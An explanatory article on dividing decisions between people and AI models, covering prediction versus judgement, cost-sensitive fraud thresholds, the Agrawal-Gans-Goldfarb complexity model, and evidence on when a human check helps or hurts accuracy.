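# Human judgement and AI predictions: how to divide the work when there is no single right decision

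## Prediction, judgement and the ways to share a decision

Human-AI decision-making divides a decision between people and a computer model. The model is usually built with machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use such models to spot stolen cards, hospitals to read scans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Newer systems use language models, which learn from large amounts of text. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes roles for them that range from giving advice to carrying out tasks with limited human involvement.

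Much of the research tests whether people get more answers right when they use a model. This requires a ground truth, a fact that someone can later check the prediction against, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. But many decisions also involve a question with no ground truth, such as how much trouble for honest customers is worth accepting to prevent one theft. No later event will settle that, because the answer depends on what people want.

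### Three parts of a decision

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish between prediction, judgement and the action that follows. Prediction means using available data to estimate a fact not yet known. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. They write the payoff as u(x, θ), the value to the decision-maker of taking action x when the situation turns out to be θ (theta). Someone who knows u can choose mechanically by multiplying each action's payoff in each situation by the probability of that situation, adding up the results for each action, and taking the action with the highest total.

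Agrawal and colleagues drop the textbook assumption that u is given. In their account, a person has to discover the payoff for each pair of action and situation, and their formal model depends on how much effort this takes. They give the example of a radiology program that reports a 66.6% chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. Those three numbers are the prediction. Before a doctor can choose between a biopsy and leaving the patient alone, someone has to value each action in each situation, which makes six payoffs. This includes judging how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer, which a scan can't show.

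Prediction and judgement are harder to separate than the theory suggests. Part of a payoff is often predictable. A bank, for example, can estimate how many wrongly blocked customers will close their accounts. A model might also learn the rest by observing what people choose. Agrawal and colleagues thought in 2019 that AI could not yet do this beyond "rudimentary experimentation in closed environments", and software has improved a great deal since. But it is still statistically difficult to separate values from beliefs, because a person who blocks a payment may hate fraud or may believe that fraud is likely, and the choice alone does not show which. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated decision-makers with known beliefs and values and tried to recover both from their choices. At realistic sample sizes, the data barely distinguished the two.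 Adding choices with known odds, which should in principle isolate the values, reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1%. This result comes from one experimental design, so it suggests that the problem is hard but does not prove that it is impossible. People can also state their payoffs directly, as they do in the next example.

### Two banks, one prediction

A bank's model puts the probability that a card payment is fraudulent at p. Blocking an honest customer costs the bank c, and letting a fraud through costs it L. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank approves the payment, its expected cost is p × L. If it blocks, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c, since blocking hurts only when the customer is honest. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule: choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. Here that means blocking when (1 − p)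 × c is smaller than p × L, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L).

Suppose a discount bank sets c at 10 and L at 200, which makes its threshold 10/210, or 4.8%. A private bank that depends on the goodwill of a few clients has the same L but sets c at 50, so its threshold is 50/250, or 20%. If a payment has p = 10%, approving it has an expected cost of 20 at either bank. Blocking it has an expected cost of 9 at the discount bank and 45 at the private bank. The discount bank should therefore block the payment and the private bank should approve it, although both accept the same prediction and neither has made a mistake.

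A better model would help both banks. If it could sort the payments with a 10% chance of fraud into some at 1% and others at 60%, the banks would agree on every one of them, because they disagree only about payments between 4.8% and 20%. Better predictions don't always resolve disagreements this way. When a city has one place in a shelter and two families who need it, people could know exactly what each family would gain and still disagree about whose gain should count for more.

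Even within fraud detection, which costs to count is a choice. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) assume that the bank contacts the card holder about every flagged payment, legitimate or not, at the same fixed cost. The bank should then block a payment when the risk of fraud exceeds that cost divided by the amount of the payment. If contact costs €10, the threshold for a €1,000 payment is 1%, so the bank is right to block one with a 10% risk even though it is very probably legitimate. For a €50 payment, the threshold is 20%. Höppner and colleagues add that a bank could replace the fixed cost with one that reflects the inconvenience to the customer, and the bank has to use its judgement to decide whether to do so.

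The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, which means that among all the cases given a probability of 10%, the event happens in about 10%. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and reprints a record from 1920 in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that had put its chance at 40 to 49%, so those forecasts ran slightly low. Poor calibration can also cost money. If payments marked 10% were fraudulent only 3% of the time, the discount bank would keep blocking them at an expected cost of 9.7 each, when approving them would cost 6. Calibration can be tested only over many cases, but anyone with enough past cases can do so without choosing values for c or L.

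### What can stand in for a right answer

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses a distinction from psychology between defined problems, which have a predetermined or conclusive solution, and ill-defined problems, such as planning, which do not. One job can include both, as when an assistant classifies an object and then suggests what to do about it. For the ill-defined part, evaluators have to measure something other than whether the answer matches a known solution.

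Auditors can check whether decisions are consistent with stated priorities. If the private bank says that c is 50 and then blocks payments at 8% risk while approving others of the same size at 30%, it contradicts itself, and an auditor can show this without knowing what c ought to be. Helzner measures this consistency on a scale. At zero, choices ignore expected payoffs; as the number rises, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected payoff more reliably. The scale doesn't assess the priorities themselves, so a bank that placed no value on its customers' time and blocked them at the slightest suspicion would score perfectly. It also requires that a single number rank all the options, which excludes people who believe that some goods cannot be compared.

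The bank can compare policies by their results on several goals, counting fraud losses, honest customers blocked and complaints. If one policy does better on every measure, the results settle the choice. More often, a lower threshold stops more fraud but blocks more honest customers, and the bank cannot tell from the counts how to weigh one against the other. Luck also affects results, so a sound decision can turn out badly. Luck averages out over a million payments, but not in a company merger, which happens once.

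Management researchers usually rely on agreement among experts when a decision has no single right answer. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) uses agreement to check whether a decision is practically sound, and cites earlier work in which the language model GPT-4 matched human evaluators more than 80% of the time on open-ended tasks. This shows that a model can reproduce those evaluators' verdicts, but not that other evaluators would have reached the same ones. Helzner faced this problem with insurance claims. To make an answer key, he would have had to ask specialists what they would choose, at considerable cost, and the key would have depended on which specialists he asked. Experts may also agree because they share training, an employer or a blind spot.

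The remaining test is acceptance by the people the decision affects, and it is the only one that consults them. But acceptance depends partly on who made the decision. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) summarises research in which people were less satisfied with a decision once they learned that an algorithm had made it, and notes that this aversion can persist even where the algorithm's decisions lead to better outcomes. Acceptance also depends on who benefits, since a family that did not get the shelter place has reason to object even if the rule was fair. People may also accept an unfair rule because they do not know what they were owed.

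### Ways to share a decision

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls choosing how to decide a second-order decision, a term it takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Their list of second-order strategies includes following rules, taking small steps and delegating. The table shows six ways to share decisions about card payments.

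| Arrangement | What happens to a payment | Who weighs the costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises | The model gives p or recommends a block; an employee decides | The employee, each time |
| The person proposes, the model criticises | The employee leans towards approval; the model sets out evidence for and against | The employee, each time |
| The model narrows the options | The model cuts ten possible responses to two; the employee picks one | Partly whoever designed the filter |
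| The model defers some cases | The model settles payments below 2% and above 60%; employees take the rest | Whoever set the limits, then the employee |
| The person delegates | An AI system approves, blocks and contacts customers without asking | The system, within its instructions |
| People fix the goals in advance | Managers set c and L; the model applies the threshold everywhere | The managers, once |

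An AI can give its recommendation before or after a person forms a provisional answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, while those who must commit to an answer first rely less on wrong recommendations. The paper also discusses "evaluative AI", the computer scientist Tim Miller's term for a model that tests a person's own hypothesis instead of offering a verdict. This suits decisions about values, because the person has to form a view before the AI can criticise it. Professionals may prefer a different kind of help. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) mentions radiologists who wanted AI to do tedious sub-tasks and gather evidence while they did the interpretation themselves.

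Narrowing the options may affect the decision more than it seems to. Some of the judging happens at the filtering stage, because an employee cannot prefer an option they never see.

Deferral, in which a system hands selected cases to a person and decides the rest, depends on the system's ability to identify the cases it handles poorly. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes a version in which people and the system agree beforehand on the regions where the system is trustworthy. A rule that defers low-confidence cases catches uncertain predictions, but it can miss cases where the values are contested. With the 10% payment, for example, the model may assign quite high confidence to its estimate of the risk, so the rule would not send the case to a person.

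In delegation, a person hands a decision over to the system, which acts without case-by-case approval. The person can hand over more or less of the work and the control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates how much of the task the AI does, how involved the person stays, and who directs the activity. Its participants often wanted the AI to do large parts of a job while people kept authority at the important points. Keeping final approval is weaker protection than it sounds. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that AI suggestions influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they have the final say.

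Fixing the goals in advance lets people make judgements when they have time to think, but the goals may not suit a case that nobody foresaw. In advance care planning, patients record how they want to be treated in case they become unable to say so. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) notes that human proxies often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress or conflict. This may be disloyalty, which a machine would avoid, or the proxy may have noticed that the illness differs from the one the patient had imagined.

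### When the pair does better, and how people misuse advice

Complementarity means that the human-AI pair does better than either the person or the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this synergy and distinguish it from augmentation, where the pair only has to do better than the person alone. In one experiment they cite, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 69%, which is augmentation without complementarity. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern on average across experiments. Augmentation can still be the relevant standard where law or ethics rules out letting the AI decide alone.

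Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the measure needs ground truth, so it can be computed only afterwards, and that it ignores fairness, accountability and the cost of the collaboration. Two poor predictors can also achieve complementarity if their joint prediction is still poor but better than either one's alone. Despite these limits, the measure is useful for the prediction half of a decision. It can't be applied to the judgement half, because there is no error to compute in setting c at 10 or at 50. Ferrario and colleagues allow that complementarity could be defined over payoffs instead of errors, but someone would first have to decide whose payoffs to use.

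One source of complementarity is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the model lacks, such as a customer's remark on the phone that she is travelling. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and a model together can outperform either one alone only if the model becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person, and that range of ability narrows as their information overlaps more. The person must also use the private information and combine it sensibly with the model's output.

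Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it, failing to act because no alert came and acting on bad guidance. Experts show this bias too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathologists abandoned correct first assessments after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work.

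In algorithm aversion, by contrast, people reject an algorithm's recommendation in favour of their own view, sometimes despite seeing evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. To an observer, this can look the same as a justified override, in which a person departs from the recommendation because it is based on payoffs that are not hers. Suppose the private bank bought its software from the discount bank, with the discount bank's costs built in, and an employee approves the 10% payment that the software recommends blocking. She accepts the 10% figure but disagrees about what her customer's goodwill is worth. Anyone relying on a log that records only how often staff depart from the software would count her as averse to algorithms.

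## An economic model of who should decide as complexity grows

The bank employee who overrode the software had worked out what her customer's goodwill was worth. Working out payoffs takes time, and a large bank cannot do it separately for every payment. Agrawal and colleagues build the formal model in their 2019 chapter around this constraint. They treat judgement as slow thought that is sometimes worth the time, and ask how much of it is still worth doing once software lowers the price of prediction.

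### One choice, two situations

The decision-maker in the model has two possible actions. The safe one yields S in every situation. The risky one yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less, depending on the situation. At the outset she does not know which situations make the risky action the better one. For any given situation, there is a chance v that the risky action would yield R. So v is the chance that she would find the risky action right for a situation if she thought it through, not the chance that the situation will arise.

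For example, a hotel owner can hold some rooms for her regular guests or give them to a group. Holding the rooms is worth 6 to her, and taking the group is worth either 10 or 0. The group is equally likely to be a wedding party or a sports team. She has never worked out whether either would suit her hotel, so v, the probability that taking the group is worth 10, is 0.5 for each kind. She would need a prediction to know which kind of group is coming, and judgement to know whether she wants that kind. With neither, taking the group has an expected value of 5, so she holds the rooms and gets 6.

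Each period that she spends thinking about one kind of group gives her an answer with probability λ (lambda). If she fails, she can try again in the next period, but a payoff that arrives one period later is worth only δ (delta) times as much. Adding up her chances of success in the first period, the second and so on, each discounted for the delay, gives the quality of her judgement:

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ).

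If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, λ̂ is about 0.909. Thinking about one kind of group therefore reduces the payoff that follows by about 9% on average. If she could judge instantly, λ̂ would be 1.

### How prediction saves wasted thought

Prediction alone doesn't help the owner. If software identifies the group as a wedding party, taking the group still has an expected value of 5, because she doesn't know whether she wants a wedding. She still holds the rooms and gets 6.

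Judgement alone helps a little. Suppose she thinks about weddings first. Half the time she decides that a wedding would be good. Taking the group is then worth 10 if it is a wedding and 5 on average if it is a team, for an overall average of 7.5. The other half of the time she decides against weddings, holds the rooms and gets 6. The average across both cases is 6.75, which falls to 6.14 after multiplying by 0.909 for the delay. If she also thinks about sports teams whenever weddings look good, her expected value drops to 6.03, because the loss from the second delay outweighs the gain from the extra thought.

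When she thinks about weddings and a sports team arrives, she has wasted the effort. With a prediction, she can wait to hear which group is coming and think only about that one. Half the time she finds that the group suits her and gets 10, and half the time she holds the rooms and gets 6. That averages 8, or 7.27 when discounted for the delay. In general, the value of prediction and judgement together is λ̂(vR + (1 − v)S), as long as this exceeds S.

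Two things are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable. The table shows the model applied to hotel owners who differ only in how fast they think.

| Chance of an answer per period (λ) | What she does without a prediction | Value without | Value with | What the prediction adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Holds the rooms | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
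| 0.4 | Holds the rooms | 6.00 | 6.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | Thinks about one kind of group | 6.14 | 7.27 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | Is about to start considering both kinds | 6.33 | 7.50 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | Thinks about one, then the other if the first looks good | 6.73 | 7.80 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | The same, with no delay | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

The slowest owner never thinks, so a prediction is useless to her. The prediction becomes more valuable as judgement gets faster, until λ reaches 0.6, where λ̂ is 0.9375. After that its value falls, because a fast thinker can prepare for both groups in advance and gains less from knowing which one to think about. In Proposition 2 of the chapter, prediction and judgement are therefore complements below a threshold value of λ̂ and substitutes above it. At the threshold, someone without a prediction would start considering the second situation as well as the first.

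In their summary, Agrawal and colleagues say that prediction and judgement are generally complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. This describes the top of the table but omits the bottom, where judgement is easy and the two are substitutes. The popular version of the argument, that cheap prediction always makes human judgement more valuable, therefore holds only if people are fairly slow at judging. This is plausible for a decision about a child's care or a company merger, but less so for a routine refund.

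The value of judgement also depends on its kind. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished the ability to spot hidden opportunities from the ability to spot hidden costs. Without a prediction, the hotel owner is inclined to refuse the group, and only discovering a hidden opportunity would change her mind. Once software identifies the group as a kind she usually likes, she is inclined to accept, and only discovering a hidden cost would change her mind. Better prediction therefore makes people who can spot hidden costs more valuable and people who can spot hidden opportunities less valuable.

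### From two situations to twenty

Complexity in the 2019 chapter means the number of distinct situations, N. To study it, Agrawal and colleagues suggest numbering the situations from the most common to the rarest and splitting them into three groups, a split they offer as speculation. Situations 1 to k come up so often that people already know the right action, so a machine can recognise the situation and carry the action out. In situations k + 1 to m, software can recognise the situation but nobody has settled what to do, so a person has to judge. Software cannot tell situations m + 1 to N apart, and a default rule applies the safe action to all of them. If μᵢ is the probability of situation i, the expected value is

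V = Σ(i = 1 to k) μᵢ(vR + (1 − v)S) + λ̂ Σ(i = k + 1 to m) μᵢ(vR + (1 − v)S) + Σ(i = m + 1 to N) μᵢS.

With the hotel's numbers, each automated situation is worth 8, each situation a person judges is worth 7.27, and each default is worth 6. The next table assumes that all situations are equally likely.

| Case | N | k | m | Automated | Judged by people | Default rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
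| Starting point | 10 | 3 | 6 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 6.98 |
| Twice as many situations | 20 | 3 | 6 | 15% | 15% | 70% | 6.49 |
| The same, with better prediction | 20 | 3 | 12 | 15% | 45% | 40% | 6.87 |
| The same, after people's answers become rules | 20 | 9 | 12 | 45% | 15% | 40% | 7.09 |

Doubling the number of situations halves the share that people judge, because the software cannot recognise the added situations and judgement is of little use to a person who doesn't know which situation she is in. Work moves to people only in the third case, when the software learns to recognise six more situations and someone has to decide what to do in each. So greater complexity creates work for human judgement only when prediction also improves, and only until people turn their answers into rules.

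Agrawal and colleagues argue that if nobody can do better than a default in the most complex cases, a machine can apply the default as well as a person can. The hardest cases may then be easier to automate than the moderately hard ones. This contradicts a common assumption in economics, argued for by Acemoglu and Restrepo, whom Agrawal and colleagues cite, that people keep an advantage over machines in more complex tasks.

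They assume without proof that judgement isn't worthwhile when the software cannot tell situations apart, but this holds in the hotel example. In the starting case, the software cannot tell four situations apart. If the owner thought about one of them and found she liked it, taking the group would be worth 10 in that situation and an average of 5 in the other three, or 6.25 overall. If she didn't like it, she would fall back on 6. Averaging the two and allowing for the delay gives 5.57, which is worse than holding the rooms straight away.

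The boundary between people and machines also moves over time. When m rises, people start to judge situations that they used to leave to the default. The organisation can then study their decisions and may find rules that it can program, which raises k. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this sequence without modelling it. It fits awkwardly with their basic set-up, in which a person forgets whatever she learns about payoffs once she has decided, because nobody would then be able to write the rules for situations 1 to k.

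The same three groups affect how a company hires outside help. A buyer can write the known actions and the default into a contract, but not a judgement that nobody has made yet. In the model, a supplier who receives a fixed price won't do the thinking that the middle group needs, so as m rises, buyers have more reason to cover their suppliers' costs instead. Agrawal and colleagues also expect employers to rely less on objective performance measures, because those measures miss the work that remains with people.

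### Imperfect predictions and default rules

The basic model assumes that the software is always right when it identifies a situation. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time, and that in the other 20% the owner meets a situation she has not thought about. The value of a case she judges falls from 7.27 to 6.82, and the value of an automated case falls from 8 to 7.5. The ranking stays the same, but the gains over the default shrink. As with deferral, the software must also recognise the cases it cannot identify, or it will apply the wrong rule to them.

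Designers sometimes have to choose between a system that makes predictions often and one that makes them accurately, and theoretical results conflict on which is better. The 2019 chapter concludes that better judgement makes accuracy more valuable relative to frequency, although the published text does not derive this. In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite under certain conditions. When people are good at spotting hidden costs, more predictions with less reliability can be better, because people catch some of the resulting mistakes. The answer depends on how large the hidden costs are compared with the gap between R and r, so neither result is a general rule.

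The case for default rules depends on two assumptions. The first is that the safe action is worth the same in every situation. A hotel owner may have such an option, but a doctor whose patient has an unexplained illness does not, because waiting is harmless for some illnesses and fatal for others. The second is that people cannot recognise a situation when the software cannot. If the hotel owner can tell from a phone call what kind of group is asking, the situations the software does not recognise are worth judging. If she could identify all four of them in the starting case, people would judge 70% of cases and the value would rise from 6.98 to 7.49. An organisation therefore needs to find out whether its staff know something about these situations that the software does not before it applies a default rule to them.

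People also have limited attention. In the 2018 paper, a person is responsible for many kinds of decision, and the more kinds she monitors, the less well she judges each one. She does best to watch the kinds with the largest hidden opportunities and costs and leave the rest to the machine, even though she would have decided some of those better herself. She keeps formal authority over them, but the machine has what economists call real authority. If the kinds with large hidden opportunities and costs become more common, which is another meaning of complexity, she does best to watch fewer kinds and judge them better, though the total amount of judging may rise or fall.

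### Whose payoffs, and who reacts

The model has only one decision-maker, who discovers her own payoffs. If two partners own the hotel, they may value weddings as differently as the two banks valued their customers' goodwill, and more time to think won't necessarily make them agree. Turning an answer into a rule then saves effort and also settles whose payoffs the machine will apply.

In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, published in the same volume as the chapter, the economist Andrea Prat (2019) accepted the main result and applied it to university admissions. A university can train a model on past students to predict an applicant's grades, although it has grades only for those whom it admitted and who chose to enrol. It doesn't know how much admitting someone with high grades contributes to its long-term goals, which include its academic reputation, its finances and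 whether its graduates become ethical and successful people. It can't learn this from more data on grades. Prat recommended studying it with theory-driven analysis of past experience or with qualitative methods.

Prat also pointed out a problem for anyone who manages the admissions office. The university could tell its staff to admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. This goal would be easy to measure and would motivate them, but it might have little to do with what the university wants. The university could instead tell them to advance its long-term reputation, which is closer to the real goal but makes it hard to know whether they are doing well. Prat suggested that as prediction gets cheaper, the balance should shift towards rewarding judgement, but he did not say how a university would measure judgement.

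His other objection is that people change their behaviour in response to the model. Applicants learn what the admissions model rewards and adapt, often with the help of paid consultants, and fraudsters do the same with a bank's software. The organisation's own choice of model thus changes future cases so that past data no longer describes them. No data exists on how people will react to a system that nobody has used, so the organisation has to reason about their incentives. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have left out other people's actions and decisions. This gap matters most in bargaining, where each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

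### Does judgement stay human?

The 2019 model also assumes that only people can judge. Many writers think this will remain true. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argued for this view in IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). He separates decisions based on facts, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from decisions based on judgement, such as what immigration policy a country should have. He expects factual decisions to follow the path of chess, where the best player was once a person, then a person working with a computer, and is now a computer alone. He thinks decisions based on judgement have no factual answer, because people's rights and values conflict, and he expects people to keep making the fundamental value judgements.

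Schneier imagines people working out the rules while machines apply them and send the hard cases back. This need not conflict with the idea that the hardest cases suit a default rule, because Agrawal and colleagues call a case hard when nobody can tell which situation they are in, while Schneier calls it hard when people understand the situation but disagree about what to do. A noise dispute between neighbours can be hard in Schneier's sense even when every fact is clear, and a default rule would not settle it fairly just because it was easy to apply.

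Ajay Agrawal has a similar view to Schneier's. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), he says that machines excel at prediction but only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. His co-author Avi Goldfarb is less categorical. In a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, he said that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgement, which moves people on to higher-level decisions. Goldfarb credited this idea to Prat's comment, but in print Prat argued that analysing large amounts of data cannot solve the judgement problem. The three economists had made Goldfarb's point themselves in their 2018 paper. Each time a person steps in because she sees a hidden cost, she gives the machine an example, and with enough examples it can anticipate her. Software can also ask people about their preferences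 directly, as some negotiating agents do.

Agrawal and colleagues listed several obstacles to this kind of learning. Some events, such as presidential elections, happen too rarely to supply enough examples. People may refuse to share the information that a machine would need, and employees who expect it to replace them have a reason to train it badly. Goldfarb, speaking to Justified Posteriors, added that tastes change and that nobody sees what would have happened if a person had chosen differently. Helzner's point that values are hard to separate from beliefs applies here too.

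Machine judgement may still work in some cases despite these obstacles. If a hotel owner has accepted or refused two hundred groups, there is probably enough evidence for software to predict her next answer, and she can check the prediction against her own answer. In a new kind of case, she has no answer yet, so the software is applying her old preferences to something she might see differently. If the partners disagree, they would still have to decide what to do, even if software could predict both of their answers perfectly.

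A reader commenting on Schneier's essay objected that once a society decides how to combine its members' values, an optimal answer probably exists, and AI would find it more easily than people do. That may be true, but people would first have to choose how to combine those values. They could count everyone equally, give priority to the worst off or protect certain rights absolutely, and these choices lead to different policies. The objection still matters in practice, because people might make such a choice once and leave thousands of later decisions to a machine.

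The person who sets the values may not be the one who uses the system. Goldfarb warned that a company choosing an AI supplier also hands over some of its judgement about what matters, so it should decide which outcomes it wants before it hears sales pitches. He described someone in charge of AI at a large healthcare organisation who used to build tools and now hears from 20 or more suppliers a week, of whom he picks one or two. Much of his skill is knowing which decisions his colleagues would give up and which they would fight to keep. Goldfarb also accepted that a few developers could gain extraordinary power, because their models apply their judgement on a very large scale. Most people could then lose their say in these judgements, even though humans would still be making them.

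*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), a later paper by the same three economists, gives a more mixed picture of what happens to the people who remain. They separate opportunity judgement, the ability to notice that something could be improved, from payoff judgement, the ability to know which action suits a situation. In their model, better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgement. They raise the value of payoff judgement only if the work becomes more accurate overall, which may not happen because people put in less effort when they have a good tool. In one version of the model, workers take the entire benefit as saved effort and accuracy doesn't change. The economists also argue that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because automating a process means fixing the judgement in advance, and a good tool makes it more valuable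 to have someone who can judge as the work proceeds.

AI's effect on workers depends on which skill previously distinguished the best ones. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) discusses a study of call centres by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which an AI tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among novice and low-skilled workers. The best agents had been better at predicting which response would work, and the tool gave everyone that ability. Where the best workers are distinguished by their judgement, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect AI to widen the gap, though they note that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgement remain scarce.

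In both Schneier's argument and the reply to it, either a person or a machine does the judging. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose that algorithms act as thought partners, helping people make the choice they would make with their most considered judgement and all the available information. In the 2019 model, such an algorithm would raise λ̂ instead of replacing the person. It would help people who judge badly because they are tired, hurried or biased. The model leaves out such errors by assuming that judgement, once reached, is correct. But nobody observes what a person would have chosen after ideal reflection, so it is hard to tell whether the algorithm has clarified her values or changed them.

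## When a human check makes a model more accurate

It is hard to test whether an algorithm has clarified someone's values, but researchers can test whether a human check makes a model's predictions more accurate by counting the right answers with and without it. A check can correct mistakes, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones, and experiments suggest that the harm is often larger than the benefit. Many organisations still assume that a check improves accuracy and ask an employee to approve each output before anyone acts on it.

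### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. Out of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many experiments tested several versions of a task. In each comparison, the researchers compared the combined result with the better of the two separate results.

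Hedges' g puts results from tasks as different as hotel reviews and medical scans on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Pairs of a person and an AI averaged −0.23 against whichever of the two did better alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, and +0.64 against people working alone. So the AI usually helped the people who used it, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would on average have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

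The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair gained 0.46 over the people when the people were stronger, but lost 0.54 relative to the AI when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. On the fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, people alone scored only 55%, and the pair scored four points below the AI. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

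The results also depended on the kind of task. The pairs lost 0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creation tasks may have gone better because they mix ideas with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do the part they do better. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments divided the task into parts beforehand, and their average gain of 0.22 could also be due to chance.

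Explaining the AI's answer and displaying its confidence are both popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference on average. The experiments varied so much that this average doesn't reliably predict the result in any particular workplace. The meta-analysis also covers only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, and it predates most of the research on current language models. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro notes that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and the article recommends randomised trials of all three arrangements.

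### Counting corrections and new mistakes

Simple accounting explains why a reviewer can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes and s the share of its right answers that she spoils. The pair is right when the model was right and she left the answer alone, or when the model was wrong and she fixed it:

pair's accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f.

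Subtracting the model's own accuracy, a, leaves the change that she makes:

change = (1 − a)f − a × s.

The first term is the share of all cases in which she corrects an error, and the second is the share in which she changes a right answer to a wrong one. Her check raises accuracy only if s is smaller than f(1 − a)/a. The table applies this condition to a reviewer who corrects 40% of a model's errors.

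| Model's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she fixes | Share of right answers she can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 270 | 108 | 14.8% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 2 | 0.2% |

To improve accuracy, she has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one with the 90% model, and more than 49 times as likely with the 98% model. A reviewer who improves accuracy can therefore start to reduce it when her organisation buys a better model. For example, if she fixes 40% of errors and spoils 3% of right answers, she raises the 90% model's accuracy to 91.3% but lowers the 98% model's to 95.9%.

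Accuracy counts all errors equally, so it can be misleading when some are worse than others. Suppose an employee checks 1,000 card payments that a bank's model would approve. She blocks 5 fraudulent payments and 60 honest ones, so she makes 55 more mistakes than the model would have. At the discount bank described earlier, a missed fraud costs 200 and a wrongly blocked customer costs 10. Her check saves 1,000 and costs 600, so the bank should keep it if her time costs less than the 400 difference. At the private bank, a wrongly blocked customer costs 50, so the same check costs 3,000 to save 1,000. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail, where it may be worth involving people who lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

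Whether a human check improves accuracy also depends on whether the model's errors cluster in cases that people can recognise. Suppose a 90% accurate model reads 1,000 scans, and 60 of its 100 errors fall among 150 blurred ones. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors but makes 6% of right answers wrong would lower accuracy to 88.6% if she checked every scan. If she checked only the blurred scans at the same rates, she would correct 24 errors and introduce about 5. Accuracy would rise to 91.9% because errors are more common among the scans she checks.

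A rule for combining two opinions is harder to design when nobody knows where the errors are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into one yes-or-no answer will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two parties, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The theorem leaves room for an arrangement in which one party steps in only to correct the other's "obvious" errors. An error is obvious in this sense only if the reviewer has some reason beyond high confidence to believe that the other party is wrong, such as a label showing that a scan belongs to a different patient.

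### Seven clinical studies

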